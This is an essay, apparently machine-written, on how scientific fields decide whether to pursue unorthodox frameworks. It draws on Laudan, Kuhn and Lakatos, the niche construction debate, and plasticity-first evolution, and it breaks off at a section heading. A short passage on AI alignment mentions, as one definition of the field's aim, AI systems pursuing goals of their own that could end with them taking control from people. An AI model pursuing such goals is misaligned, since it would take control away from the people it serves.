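# How scientific fields tell promising unorthodox frameworks from unproductive ones: evolutionary biology and AI alignment

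## Frameworks, consensus and the choice to pursue an idea

A heterodox framework is a set of concepts and claims that contradicts part of a scientific field's consensus or seeks to replace it. Some of these frameworks carry a foundational claim, which is that the field must rebuild its basic concepts on the new framework and cannot simply add the new ideas to the old ones. When an outsider makes such a claim, researchers usually have to decide whether to pursue it before anyone has produced the evidence that would settle the question. They may lose decades to an error if they ignore a correct challenge, but pursuing every challenge would use up grants, journal pages and students' careers on ideas that mostly lead nowhere.

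Evolutionary biologists have faced many unorthodox frameworks, and their published arguments show in some detail how they judged them. AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, is a far younger field. Its researchers have begun to receive similar proposals, some drawn from theories of living things.

### Standard evolutionary theory

Challengers in evolutionary biology mostly define themselves against a single body of theory, the Modern Synthesis. Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright began the mathematical work for it in the 1910s and 1920s, and biologists assembled the rest between about 1930 and 1950. Standard evolutionary theory is the consensus that descends from it. According to *Evolving a Field*, a 2026 article on the study of human evolution, the founders of the synthesis disagreed a good deal among themselves. A set of predictive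 models with well-defined assumptions united their work.

The models treat a population as a pool of gene copies. A gene can have several versions, called alleles, and a population evolves when an allele's share of the pool changes from one generation to the next. Four processes change this share, and their effects are easiest to see when each individual carries one copy of a gene and half of the population carries allele A.

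- Selection occurs when carriers of one allele leave more offspring than carriers of another. If A has frequency p and its carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, the next frequency is p(1 + s) / (1 + sp). With a 10% advantage, A rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation, and after fifty generations it exceeds 99%.
- Drift is change by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others for reasons unconnected with their genes. In a population of 100, a typical chance movement from 50% is about five percentage points per generation, up or down. In a population of 10,000 it is about half a point.
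- Mutation turns one allele into another through copying errors. If one copy of A in 100,000 mutates per generation, A falls from 50% to 49.9995%. Mutation hardly moves frequencies by itself, but it is the original source of new alleles.
- Migration brings in alleles from elsewhere. If a tenth of the population arrives from a neighbouring group in which 90% carry A, the frequency rises from 50% to 54%.

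Standard theory also holds that mutation is random with respect to need, so a drought does not make drought-resisting mutations more likely to arise. Drift has no direction, and migration only moves existing alleles. Selection is therefore the only process that regularly fits organisms to their surroundings. Many challengers dispute this special role, including proponents of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis. *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* (Müller, 2017) describes that framework as different from standard theory in its core logic.

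### Truth, promise and foundational status

People arguing about an unorthodox framework tend to conflate three questions: whether its claims are true, whether it is worth pursuing, and whether it should be the foundation of the field. The answers can differ, as the history of stomach ulcers shows.

In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren suspected bacteria. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, lists the evidence against their theory: a great deal of research supported the acid theory, treatments based on it worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study had suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. The 1954 study turned out to be misleading, but nobody could know that in 1980, and a doctor who then thought the bacterial theory probably false was reading the evidence correctly.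 Marshall and Warren were still right to pursue it, and they later won a Nobel Prize. Medicine had long accepted that bacteria cause disease, so doctors could adopt the new theory without changing the basic concepts of their field.

A framework must be more than true to count as foundational. When the biologist Kevin Laland and colleagues called for changes in how their field thinks about causes, two critics, Dickins and Barton, replied that a paradigm shift would need novel predictions "that biologists do not already make or conceive of". In *More on how and why*, Laland and colleagues (2013) thought this demand not unreasonable, though they found the talk of paradigm shifts unhelpful. A framework could be entirely correct and still fail this standard if it is only a redescription, restating known findings in a new vocabulary without adding predictions or methods.

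### Acceptance and pursuit

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished whether a theory is true from whether it is promising. Accepting a theory means believing it, or at least treating it as true. Pursuing a theory means judging it worth the time and money to state it more exactly, extend it to new cases, and draw out and test its consequences, none of which requires believing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) point out in *Rationally warranted promise* that acceptance and pursuit also call for different kinds of reasoning. A suggestive analogy, for example, can be a good reason to investigate a theory even though it is a poor reason to believe it. Rival theories can also coexist more easily while they are only being pursued, since nobody yet has to say which is the best account.

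Deciding whether to pursue an idea is a different kind of judgment from deciding whether to accept it, rather than the same judgment with a lower threshold. Duerr and Fischer, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty. Researchers must weigh the value of the possible results, and how likely the work is to produce them, against the effort required. For example, a funder can sensibly pay for a cheap trial with a 5% chance of overturning a treatment that millions of people take, even while thinking the new theory is 95% likely to be wrong. Duerr and Fischer concede that in practice this weighing seldom reduces to a calculation.

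Some features of an idea make pursuing it more likely to be productive, whether or not the idea is true. Fleisher's main example is testability. Most testable theories are false, so testability is weak evidence for a theory, but researchers can learn from a good test even when the theory fails it. The search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was an unusually clear case because physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

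Laudan also proposed that scientists should accept the theory with the greatest overall success in solving problems, and pursue the research tradition that is now solving them at the higher rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarises his rule. Nearly everyone today accepts some distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, but the rule has fared less well. There is no agreed way to count problems. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, asks whether the "problem of the planets" is one problem or eight, and notes that rival traditions may count differently. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with cognitive science in mind, when scholars were still arguing over whether that field was worth pursuing. The worst difficulty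 for heterodox frameworks is that a new research programme cannot have much success before somebody develops it, an objection that *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on the same problem, raises against any test of past success. Laudan's rule therefore gives almost no guidance on a challenger without results, though it works for one that already has a few years of them.

### Kuhn's values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who gave "paradigm" its modern use, names five qualities that scientists look for when choosing between theories. A good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories of related matters. It has broad scope, with consequences well beyond the facts it was first meant to explain. It is simple,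 bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading to new phenomena or to relationships that nobody had noticed.

Kuhn thought these values were real and widely shared, but that two competent scientists could hold them and still disagree. His example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred one. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time, including its explanation of why stones fall, required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if it was measured by the number of circles needed to explain the broad pattern of each planet's motion (one, against Ptolemy's two), but it favoured neither if it was measured by the arithmetic needed to find a planet on a given night. Accuracy, which Kuhn considered the most nearly decisive value, favoured neither system until Kepler drastically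 revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

That delay shows why the list is a weak guide to early decisions. Kepler got accurate predictions from the sun-centred system because he had already committed to it on other grounds. Fruitfulness has the same defect, since an idea can't produce results if nobody works on it. Kuhn's answer was to trust the collective judgement of trained scientists. That is reasonable advice for most disputes, but it helps little when the challenger argues that scientists' training has taught them the wrong concepts.

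### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and alter the belt. If a planet strays from its Newtonian path, for example, they look for an unseen body that is pulling on it. Lakatos had no objection to such alterations, but he judged a programme by what they achieve. A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict novel facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its novel predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures afterwards.

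The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives Lakatos's favourite examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly calculate when and where a comet would reappear decades later. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and explained the revolution in Russia after it had happened.

Supporters of heterodox frameworks often point to known findings that their framework explains. Lakatos later adopted an amendment by Elie Zahar under which a known fact can count as novel if no rival programme predicts it and the programme's core was not devised to explain it. An oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades counts in favour of general relativity, because Einstein had designed the theory for other problems. Known anomalies give much less support to a framework that its author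 built to explain them.

These criteria work best in hindsight. Lakatos did not say how far a programme must degenerate before researchers should leave it, and he insisted that degenerating programmes can recover. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If funders withdraw money from degenerating programmes, they will end some that were about to recover. If they don't, calling a programme "degenerating" has no consequences, and scientists may do as they like. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists or grant-giving agencies. He asked only that supporters of a failing programme admit its failures openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as still unanswered.

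A research programme judged to be degenerating can later overtake its rival. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead. Lakatos's categories are still useful for describing a programme's record, but a funder who uses them to predict its success goes beyond what Lakatos claimed.

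### AI alignment as a pre-paradigmatic field

Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan all had in mind fields with an established theory to defend, which AI alignment hardly has. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the common description of the field's problem as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, but there is a good deal of disagreement about what this means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that go by the same name. An aligned system may be one that reliably does the task its developers intend, one that does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, or one that does not pursue goals of its own that could end with AI systems taking control from people. These ideals can conflict in practice. A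 researcher worried about misinformation will want models that make fewer false statements, but a researcher worried about takeover may object to this improvement, unless other safeguards come with it, because it makes the models more capable.

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Kuhn's account of mature science, in which a community shares a paradigm and spends most of its time solving puzzles within it. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, the research group Dovetail defines the word to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail adds that they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need explaining.

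Even that agreement has limits. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety believing that current strategies will be enough, but the article maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Researchers do share a set of practices. LaCroix's list includes training models on human feedback, making them robust, studying their internal workings and evaluating them once people are using them. A heterodox framework in alignment therefore tends to contradict common practices and the assumptions behind them, whereas one in biology contradicts a textbook theory. People sometimes call alignment "pre-paradigmatic" to invite new foundations. That status makes it reasonable to look for them, but it doesn't give any particular proposal a stronger claim to funding.

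### Four outcomes

Challenges to a consensus end in different ways, and four terms are enough to describe where each one stands.

| Outcome | What the field does |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Accepts the challenger's central claim and revises the part of the consensus that it contradicted |
| Absorbed | Keeps the challenger's findings and rejects the foundational claim |
| Refuted | Rejects the central claim because evidence contradicts it |
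| Unresolved | Has no result, or no agreed test, that decides the matter |

The bacterial theory of ulcers was clearly adopted. Larger frameworks are often harder to classify because they combine several claims, and a field may adopt one, refute another and leave a third open. Each claim then needs its own label. Labels can also change over time. Anyone who labelled the environmental account of IQ differences "refuted" in 1974 would have had to withdraw that label in 1987. Finally, labels record how a challenge ended, not whether it was worth pursuing. The decision to look for bacteria would have been just as sound if Marshall and Warren had found none and their theory had failed.

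## Niche construction: a real phenomenon and a disputed process

Niche construction refers to the changes organisms make to their own or other organisms' environments. Beavers build dams, earthworms alter the soil, and trees shade the ground beneath them. Darwin wrote books about earthworms and coral reefs, and nobody in the present debate doubts that these changes occur or that they can alter natural selection.

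The dispute is over a larger claim, which John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman made in their 2003 book *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*. They wanted biologists to regard niche construction as "a second major participant in evolution" after natural selection, and they argued that it "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". Manning and Godfray quoted both statements in *Niche Markets*, their 2004 review of the book, and called them bold. Biologists already accepted that niche construction occurs, and most of the later argument is about how much support this gives to the larger claim.

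### The theory

The idea came from the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin, who objected in the early 1980s to the view that organisms adapt passively to conditions the environment sets. Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988 and was the first to argue that it is an evolutionary process. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) traces this history and sets out the theory's main concepts.

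One of them is reciprocal causation. In the simplest picture of adaptation, the environment selects among organisms and the population changes to suit it. In niche construction theory, organisms also change their environment, which alters the selection acting on them. For example, a beaver's dam creates a lake, and the lake changes which beavers do best, affecting traits that range from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease.

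Organisms can also inherit an environment that earlier generations altered, which is called ecological inheritance. A beaver dam, its lake and the lodge often last longer than the beavers that built them, so later generations inherit them along with their genes. Unlike genes, the altered environment can also pass to neighbours and to other species that live there.

Richard Dawkins had already described beaver dams as "extended phenotypes", adaptations that a gene produces outside its carrier's body. Niche construction is a broader concept because it includes by-products and learned behaviour. Seabirds, for example, feed at sea and fertilise islands with their droppings. When people introduced foxes to the Aleutian Islands and the foxes ate the birds, grassland turned into tundra. The grassland was a by-product of the birds' activity, not an adaptation, but it could still alter selection on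 many species.

The formal definition is broader still, covering any change that an organism makes through its metabolism, activities or choices, including the layer of warm air around a mammal's body. The theory's founders chose this breadth because effects that look trivial can turn out to be important. For researchers testing whether niche construction has affected evolution in a particular case, Laland and his co-authors recommend a stricter standard with three conditions: the organism must significantly modify its environment, the modification must change selection on some population, and that population must evolve in response.

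### Time lags and momentum

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman built mathematical models of this feedback in the 1990s. The simplest has two genes. Allele E of the first gene causes its carriers to build up some resource, such as a lake. Allele A of the second gene has an advantage over its alternative, a, when the resource is above half of its maximum, and a has the advantage when it is below half. The amount of the resource, R, depends on how common E has been over the last n generations. If every generation's work counts equally, then

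R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where each p is the frequency of E in one of those generations.

The averaging delays selection's response to changes in E. Suppose that n is 10 and that E spreads by five percentage points per generation, from 5% in generation 1 to 100% in generation 20. E passes 50% in generation 11, but the ten-generation average doesn't pass 50% until generation 15, so selection keeps favouring a for four generations after E becomes the more common allele. If conditions then change and E declines at the same speed, it falls below 50% in generation 31, but A keeps its advantage through generation 34 because the resource that earlier generations built up is still there. Modellers call the slow start inertia and the continued movement momentum. Both increase with the weight given to older generations' work relative to recent work.

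In other models, an allele that would normally be harmful can spread to the whole population. A building habit that directly reduces its carriers' fitness can also spread if it creates conditions that favour another trait they happen to have, or if its benefits go to distant descendants.

These results come from the ordinary equations of population genetics. They give biologists good reason to study ecological inheritance, since a model without it would get the timing of evolution wrong. They also weaken the case for reformulating standard theory, because they show that it can represent the feedback when modelers include it.

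### Lactose tolerance, explained twice

Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. The alleles that let adults digest it are common in populations with a history of dairy farming. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) explain this pattern first in the standard way and then as an advocate of niche construction would.

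In the standard account, people took up dairy farming and began to consume more lactose. Adults who could digest it then left more offspring than adults who could not, so selection made the allele for digesting lactose more common. Farming has the same role in this account that a change of climate would have. It altered what selection favoured, and selection caused the evolutionary change.

The niche-construction account describes the same events in the same order but treats farming as the cause of the episode, not just its setting. Laland gives three reasons for treating farming differently from a change of climate. First, farmers act on knowledge, so they push the environment into states it would not otherwise reach. Second, the supply of milk depends on how many people keep dairy animals, often over many generations, so the environment changes with the population, unlike the weather. Third,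 there is no gene for dairy farming. The allele for digesting milk spread because of a cultural practice, and earlier selection cannot adequately explain why that practice arose.

The two accounts therefore disagree about which event to call the cause. Biologists once disagreed about the facts too. Some had long held that the alleles spread first and dairying followed, but researchers sympathetic to niche construction, or to the related study of how genes and culture evolve together, established that dairying came first. Laland counts this as a success for his approach. The sceptics among his co-authors replied that one hypothesis within standard theory was wrong and that another explained the facts.

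The sceptics have the stronger argument here. Standard theory did not require the alleles to come first. Also, one model the paper cites for the new view dates from 1986, two years before Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction", so much of the credit belongs to the study of genes and culture. Both sides agreed that the two accounts now differ more in style of explanation than in findings or predictions.

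### The 2014 collaboration

The paper that contains these two accounts began as a critique of niche construction theory. Thomas Scott-Phillips, David Shuker, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West wrote it and sent it to Laland for comments. According to a footnote on the first page, the discussion that followed persuaded the four that a joint paper would be more useful and balanced, so Laland became an author. This made the paper an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state what they disagree about, or to agree on a test, and publish jointly.

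Laland conceded that biologists had studied many kinds of niche construction for decades, that they could go on doing so with standard theory, and that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle. He also accepted that it does not yet make a general, formal prediction about adaptation of the kind that the theory of natural selection makes. The sceptics conceded only that the theory had produced new predictions and might have drawn attention to neglected topics, such as the long-term effects of beaver dams. They thought that any new approach could do as much if its proponents picked an unstudied area and modelled it.

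Four disagreements remained at the centre of the dispute.

| Question | Sceptics | Laland |
|---|---|---|
| Is niche construction an evolutionary process? | No. It can cause selection, but it is not itself one of the four processes that change gene frequencies | Yes. Whatever systematically biases selection should count as a process |
| Do organisms systematically make their environments suit them? | No. Their effects can raise or lower fitness | Yes, usually, at least in the short term |
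| Did biologists neglect important aspects of it? | No | Yes |
| Does evolutionary theory need reformulating? | No | Yes |

The disagreement over the word "process" is partly about definitions. The sceptics define an evolutionary process as a way in which gene frequencies change, and count only selection, drift, mutation and migration. A drought can cause selection, but nobody lists it as a fifth process, and the sceptics saw no reason to treat a dam differently. Laland wanted the term to cover anything that systematically affects the direction or rate of evolution. Laland and the sceptics agreed that most biologists probably shared the sceptics' usage and that a sizable minority shared Laland's. Uller and Helantera (2017) also describe a debate among biologists about which processes are fundamental to evolution. The philosophers Aaby and Ramsey distinguish several interpretations of niche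 construction, and reserve the label "revisionary" for the one in which it runs parallel to selection and alters the causal structure of evolution.

No experiment can tell biologists which definition to use, but Laland's depends on a factual claim. It counts niche construction as a process only if the effects on selection are systematic, and the sceptics doubted that they are. Parasites that compete inside a host, for example, may extract its resources so fast that they kill it sooner, which changes their environment without improving it. Laland replied that an animal that altered its surroundings at random could not stay alive. Both sides thought evidence might settle this point, but they disagreed about how easy it would be to collect.

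Whether biologists neglected niche construction depends on how the term is defined. If it covers everything that organisms do to their surroundings, it includes sexual selection, social evolution and the coevolution of predators and prey, which are among the most thoroughly studied subjects in biology. The sceptics objected that the theory's advocates used a definition that includes everything and then complained that nobody had studied it. The biologist Edmund Brodie had made a similar objection in a 2005 review, which *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* quotes at length. He called it a "straw man" to suggest that biologists see selection as a force that living things do not affect. Laland answered that earlier work had been piecemeal and that nobody had examined the consequences of niche construction in general. This is a fair description of work on ecological inheritance,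 where the models did find something new, but it does not support the claim that biologists neglected everything the formal definition covers.

Laland's best argument was a reply to sceptics who wanted niche construction theory to predict in advance something that standard theory could not explain. He pointed out that many useful theories would fail this test, including kin selection, the theory that animals evolve to help relatives because relatives share their genes. Older theory could have made the same predictions, but nobody had used it to make them. This is a good argument for pursuing niche construction theory, since a framework can be useful if it leads researchers to ask questions they would otherwise have missed. It supports the foundational claim much less, because biologists accepted kin selection without giving up the view that evolution is change in gene frequencies, and they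 could do the same with ecological inheritance.

### From the dispute to a prediction

In *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, written for a general audience, Laland recalls that his co-authors' doubts about whether the question was testable led him to look for a test. *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, 2017) presents ten predictions that follow from the theory.

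Their reasoning starts from artificial selection. A breeder who wants higher yields selects for them year after year, so the population moves steadily in one direction. Selection in the wild is usually more erratic. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, Peter and Rosemary Grant found that selection on the body size and beak shape of finches changed several times during their study because the environment fluctuated unpredictably. Selection produced by niche construction should fall somewhere in between. A nest protects eggs from the weather in good years and bad, and each generation of birds builds much the same nest.

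Three of the predictions concern the selection that such environments produce:

- Selection from constructed environments should vary less over time and from place to place.
- Where organisms have long buffered their environment, as nest-builders do, selection should also be weaker.
- Where a form of niche construction is new, selection should at first be unusually strong and then weaken as the population adapts.

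An insect species that moves into birds' nests should therefore evolve faster than its relatives at first and more slowly later. This third prediction makes the theory much easier to refute because it specifies when the effect should reverse.

### Measuring selection in the wild

Clark, Deffner and colleagues, including Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, tested the first two predictions in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (2020). They reanalysed selection gradients that other biologists had measured in wild populations.

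A selection gradient measures how strongly selection acts on a trait. It is the slope of the line that relates relative fitness (an individual's survival or number of offspring divided by the population average) to the trait, measured in standard deviations, with the other measured traits held constant. If the gradient for leg length in a population of birds is 0.2, a bird whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average has a relative fitness about 0.2 higher than an otherwise similar bird with average legs. A negative gradient means that selection favours shorter legs. Researchers hold other traits constant because large birds tend to have long legs, so selection for size alone would otherwise look like selection for leg length.

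Clark and colleagues collected 1,045 gradients from studies that measured the same trait in the same population in different years, and 257 from studies that compared populations in different places. They sorted the gradients by the source of selection. A source was "constructed" if it was mainly something that organisms made or chose, and kept within limits, such as a nest or burrow. It was "non-constructed" if organisms had little or no influence on it, and "mixed" if it clearly had elements of both.

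| Source of selection | Gradients over time | Studies | Gradients over space | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-constructed | 534 | 20 | 102 | 9 |
| Mixed | 463 | 12 | 84 | 3 |
| Constructed | 48 | 3 | 71 | 2 |
| Total | 1,045 | 26 | 257 | 11 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, so the study columns do not add up to their totals. The main results leave out borderline cases, which leaves 979 gradients over time and 241 over space.

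Sorting was the step most open to bias, and the team took precautions. Andrew Clark and Dominik Deffner, who had not previously published on niche construction, each coded the cases without seeing the values of the gradients. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.91 for the data over time and 0.95 for the data over space. John Endler, an expert on measuring selection, described himself as a sceptic of niche construction theory, though he had helped to write the predictions.

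The statistical model divides each measured gradient, β, into four parts:

β = μ + u + m + e

Here μ is the average for the category (constructed or non-constructed, for example), u is how far a particular series of measurements differs from that average, m is sampling error and e is the remaining variation between years or places. The first prediction is that e varies less when the source is constructed. To make this variation easier to grasp, the team converted it into the average difference between two randomly chosen years. If e has a variance of 0.01, the gradients in two such years differ by about 0.11 on average.

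The prediction about variation over time succeeded. In the main analysis, the team combined constructed with mixed sources because so few were purely constructed. Selection from this combined group varied substantially less from year to year than selection from non-constructed sources, and the 99% credible intervals did not overlap. (A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and data.) The result was much the same when the team counted only physical artefacts or only choices, such as where to live. It also held whether the species under selection or another species had done the constructing. When the team deliberately misclassified a random 10% of the data, the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of 1,000 trials.

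The other results were less conclusive. Selection from the combined group was also weaker on average, but the distributions partly overlapped, and Clark and colleagues describe the differences in strength as modest but consistent. The gap was clearer for purely constructed sources. Variation between places was somewhat lower in the combined group, with wide uncertainty, and the direction of the difference reversed when the analysis included only studies that had measured both kinds of source. Clark and colleagues put little weight on any of the spatial results because the sample was so small. When they cut the data over time to the same size, the difference in those data disappeared in 28% of trials.

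### How much the test supports the theory

The evidence is narrower than the total of 1,045 gradients suggests. Only 48 came from purely constructed sources, and these were drawn from three studies of three species, forming 16 series that average three years each. Mixed cases make up about nine-tenths of the combined group, so the main result is largely a comparison between mixed and non-constructed sources. If organisms' control of the environment steadies selection, mixed sources should fall between the other two categories, as the authors expected. They did for the strength of selection, but not for its variation over time.

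The sorting rules also partly explain the result. A source counted as constructed only if organisms regulated it consistently, and when several species affected the same trait inconsistently, the coders classed the source as non-constructed. Consistently regulated environments are likely to show steady selection almost by definition. Blind coding prevents researchers from fitting their labels to the results, but it cannot remove a bias built into the labels. The finding is still informative, since a regulated nest temperature need not have produced steady selection on a chick's traits, but it supports a narrower claim than one about niche construction in general.

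The result also does little to distinguish niche construction theory from standard theory. Natural selection should favour nests that protect eggs from the weather, and better protection should mean that the weather causes less selection. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their findings fit how selection should shape such behaviour, and that many researchers will find them intuitive. The result counts against the sceptics' particular doubt that organisms change environments systematically, but not against the theory they were defending.

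Most importantly, evidence that selection is weaker and steadier does not show that evolution is directed. Laland and his co-authors argue that niche construction should count as a process because it steers evolution along particular paths. A nest that protects a chick shows that organisms can dampen selection, but showing that they steer evolution would require evidence about what evolves next. The 2017 paper predicted, for example, that web-building in spiders should lead to larger or more refined webs, then to spiders that tolerate each other's company, and then to reduced aggression. Clark and colleagues did not test such sequences, and they acknowledge that they have not shown any bias in evolution itself. They also could not test the prediction about new forms of niche construction, because only eight gradients in their data qualified. They call the analysis "provisional rather than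 definitive", which seems right.

### The exchange of 2017

In 2017, while Laland's group was working on its test, Manan Gupta and four colleagues at Indian research institutes published a harsher critique in the *Journal of Genetics*. The biologist Jerry Coyne summarised a draft on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Niche construction does it represent a vastly neglected phenomenon in evolutionary thought* (2017), and agreed with most of it.

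The critics argued that nearly every evolutionary change alters the environment, so nearly everything counts as niche construction. They also gave examples that biologists had long understood. When experimenters crowd fruit-fly larvae into a vial, the larvae foul their food and two types evolve, one that develops quickly and gets out early and one that develops slowly and tolerates the waste. Geneticists had also built many models in which one gene affects the fitness of variants of another. Models of niche construction do the same but add a time lag. The critics called niche construction a "modifier" of how selection acts in particular cases and denied that it is the same kind of process as selection. They also accused its advocates of manufacturing support through repetition, as part of a "post-truth tendency within science". Coyne thought this charge unnecessary and "a bit mean".

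Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) replied in *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target* that they had never said biologists neglected the phenomenon. Earlier empirical work takes up 65 pages of their 2003 book, and its subtitle refers to biologists' failure to recognise niche construction as a process. They estimated that there were 30 to 40 mathematical papers on the theory, within a wider literature of more than a thousand articles, and asked readers to judge the theory by its usefulness to research. They also wrote that the critique "should never have been published", and that Gupta et al. should have approached them first, as the sceptics had in 2014.

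In a rejoinder, *Feldman et al. do protest too much, we think*, Gupta, Prasad and colleagues (2017) pointed out that they had already addressed the claim about process. They argued that biologists had for decades used organisms' effects on their environments to explain adaptation, and that only the label was new. They objected to overblown claims, not to research on niche construction. They also complained that the reply had not answered their main theoretical question, which was what major insights niche construction models had produced that were not already obvious from comparable standard models.

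It was a reasonable question, and a list of journals and a count of articles do not answer it. A large literature shows that researchers like a vocabulary, but they can also use it to redescribe what they already know. But Feldman and colleagues were right that almost any result can look obvious in retrospect. The exchange advanced the debate less than the 2014 paper did, because that paper, though it covered much of the same ground, ended with a list of agreed points and a factual question that somebody could try to answer.

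### Absorbed, with one question open

Biologists were still debating the theory's status after the 2020 test. A 2022 review, *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, includes a section on whether niche construction is an evolutionary process. It repeats the point that organisms' effects on selection have been part of evolutionary theory since Darwin and appeared in its earliest mathematical models. No one seems to have repeated Clark and colleagues' test on a larger scale or directly tested the prediction about new forms of niche construction.

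Niche construction theory is best labelled "absorbed". Biologists can use its models of ecological inheritance without changing their basic concepts, and the sceptics of 2014 accepted that it had generated some new insights. Most biologists have not accepted that these results require reformulating evolutionary theory, and advocates of niche construction theory have not produced a finding that would require it. The label applies only to the theory, because biologists never disputed the phenomenon itself.

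Biologists have not resolved whether niche construction systematically steers evolution. Better evidence would come from experiments that compare constructed and non-constructed sources of selection in the same population. Clark and colleagues cite a 2010 study of a plant with a specialised pollinator, which found weaker selection on the parts of the flower that must fit the pollinator's body than on the flower's other traits. They would want many such experiments before considering the question settled.

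## Plasticity-first evolution: a broad idea turned into a testable sequence

The founders of niche construction theory took nearly thirty years to publish a list of specific predictions. The delay was much longer for plasticity-first evolution, an early version of which the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Nobody assembled the tests it would have to pass until 2016.

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Many plants, for example, grow larger leaves in shade than in full sun. Biologists agree that plasticity is common, but they disagree about its role in the origin of new adaptations. In the usual account, a new trait begins with a mutation, which selection then spreads. According to the plasticity-first hypothesis, a new trait can begin as a response to a new environment, and the genetic change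 comes afterwards. Supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis count this hypothesis among their main reasons for revising standard theory.

### From an induced trait to a fixed one

Levis and Pfennig (2016), in *Evaluating 'Plasticity-First' Evolution in Nature*, describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. A population meets a new environment, and many of its members develop differently as a result. The rest of the body adjusts to the change, so the altered organism can still function.
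2. Individuals differ in how they respond, because they carry different alleles that had little or no visible effect in the old environment. Biologists call this cryptic genetic variation.
3. Selection favours the individuals whose response suits the new conditions. Over many generations it improves the trait and changes how readily the environment triggers it. This step is genetic accommodation.
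4. Selection may preserve the organism's ability to switch between the old trait and the new one. Alternatively, the new trait may stop depending on the environment and appear in every individual. This extreme form of accommodation is genetic assimilation.

To follow these changes, biologists use reaction norms. A reaction norm is the set of traits that one genotype produces across a range of environments, usually drawn as a line on a graph. In the simplest case the line is straight:

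trait = a + bE

Here E describes the environment, a is the value of the trait when E is 0, and b is the slope. If b is 0, the line is flat and the genotype isn't plastic for that trait.

Imagine some tadpoles that have always eaten detritus and now find only shrimp. Let E be 0 for detritus and 1 for shrimp, and suppose that there are three genotypes. All three have a gut 100 mm long on detritus, but b is +10 for the first, 0 for the second and −20 for the third. Selection cannot distinguish between them while they eat detritus. On shrimp, their guts are 110, 100 and 80 mm long. If the best length for digesting shrimp is 60 mm, the third genotype will leave the most offspring, and its descendants might then evolve like this:

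| Stage | a | b | Gut on detritus | Gut on shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third genotype at the start | 100 | −20 | 100 mm | 80 mm |
| Selection strengthens the response | 100 | −40 | 100 mm | 60 mm |
| The trait depends less on diet | 80 | −20 | 80 mm | 60 mm |
| Assimilation is complete | 60 | 0 | 60 mm | 60 mm |

The tadpoles in the last three rows look identical when they eat shrimp, so a biologist has to raise some of them on detritus to find out whether assimilation has occurred.

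*Phenotypic plasticity, canalization, and the origins of novelty* (Levis and Pfennig, 2018) gives two reasons the plastic response can disappear. If maintaining the response reduces fitness, selection can remove it. If the tadpoles never encounter detritus, selection also no longer preserves the genes for a long gut, and mutation or drift can gradually disable them.

### Baldwin, Waddington and West-Eberhard

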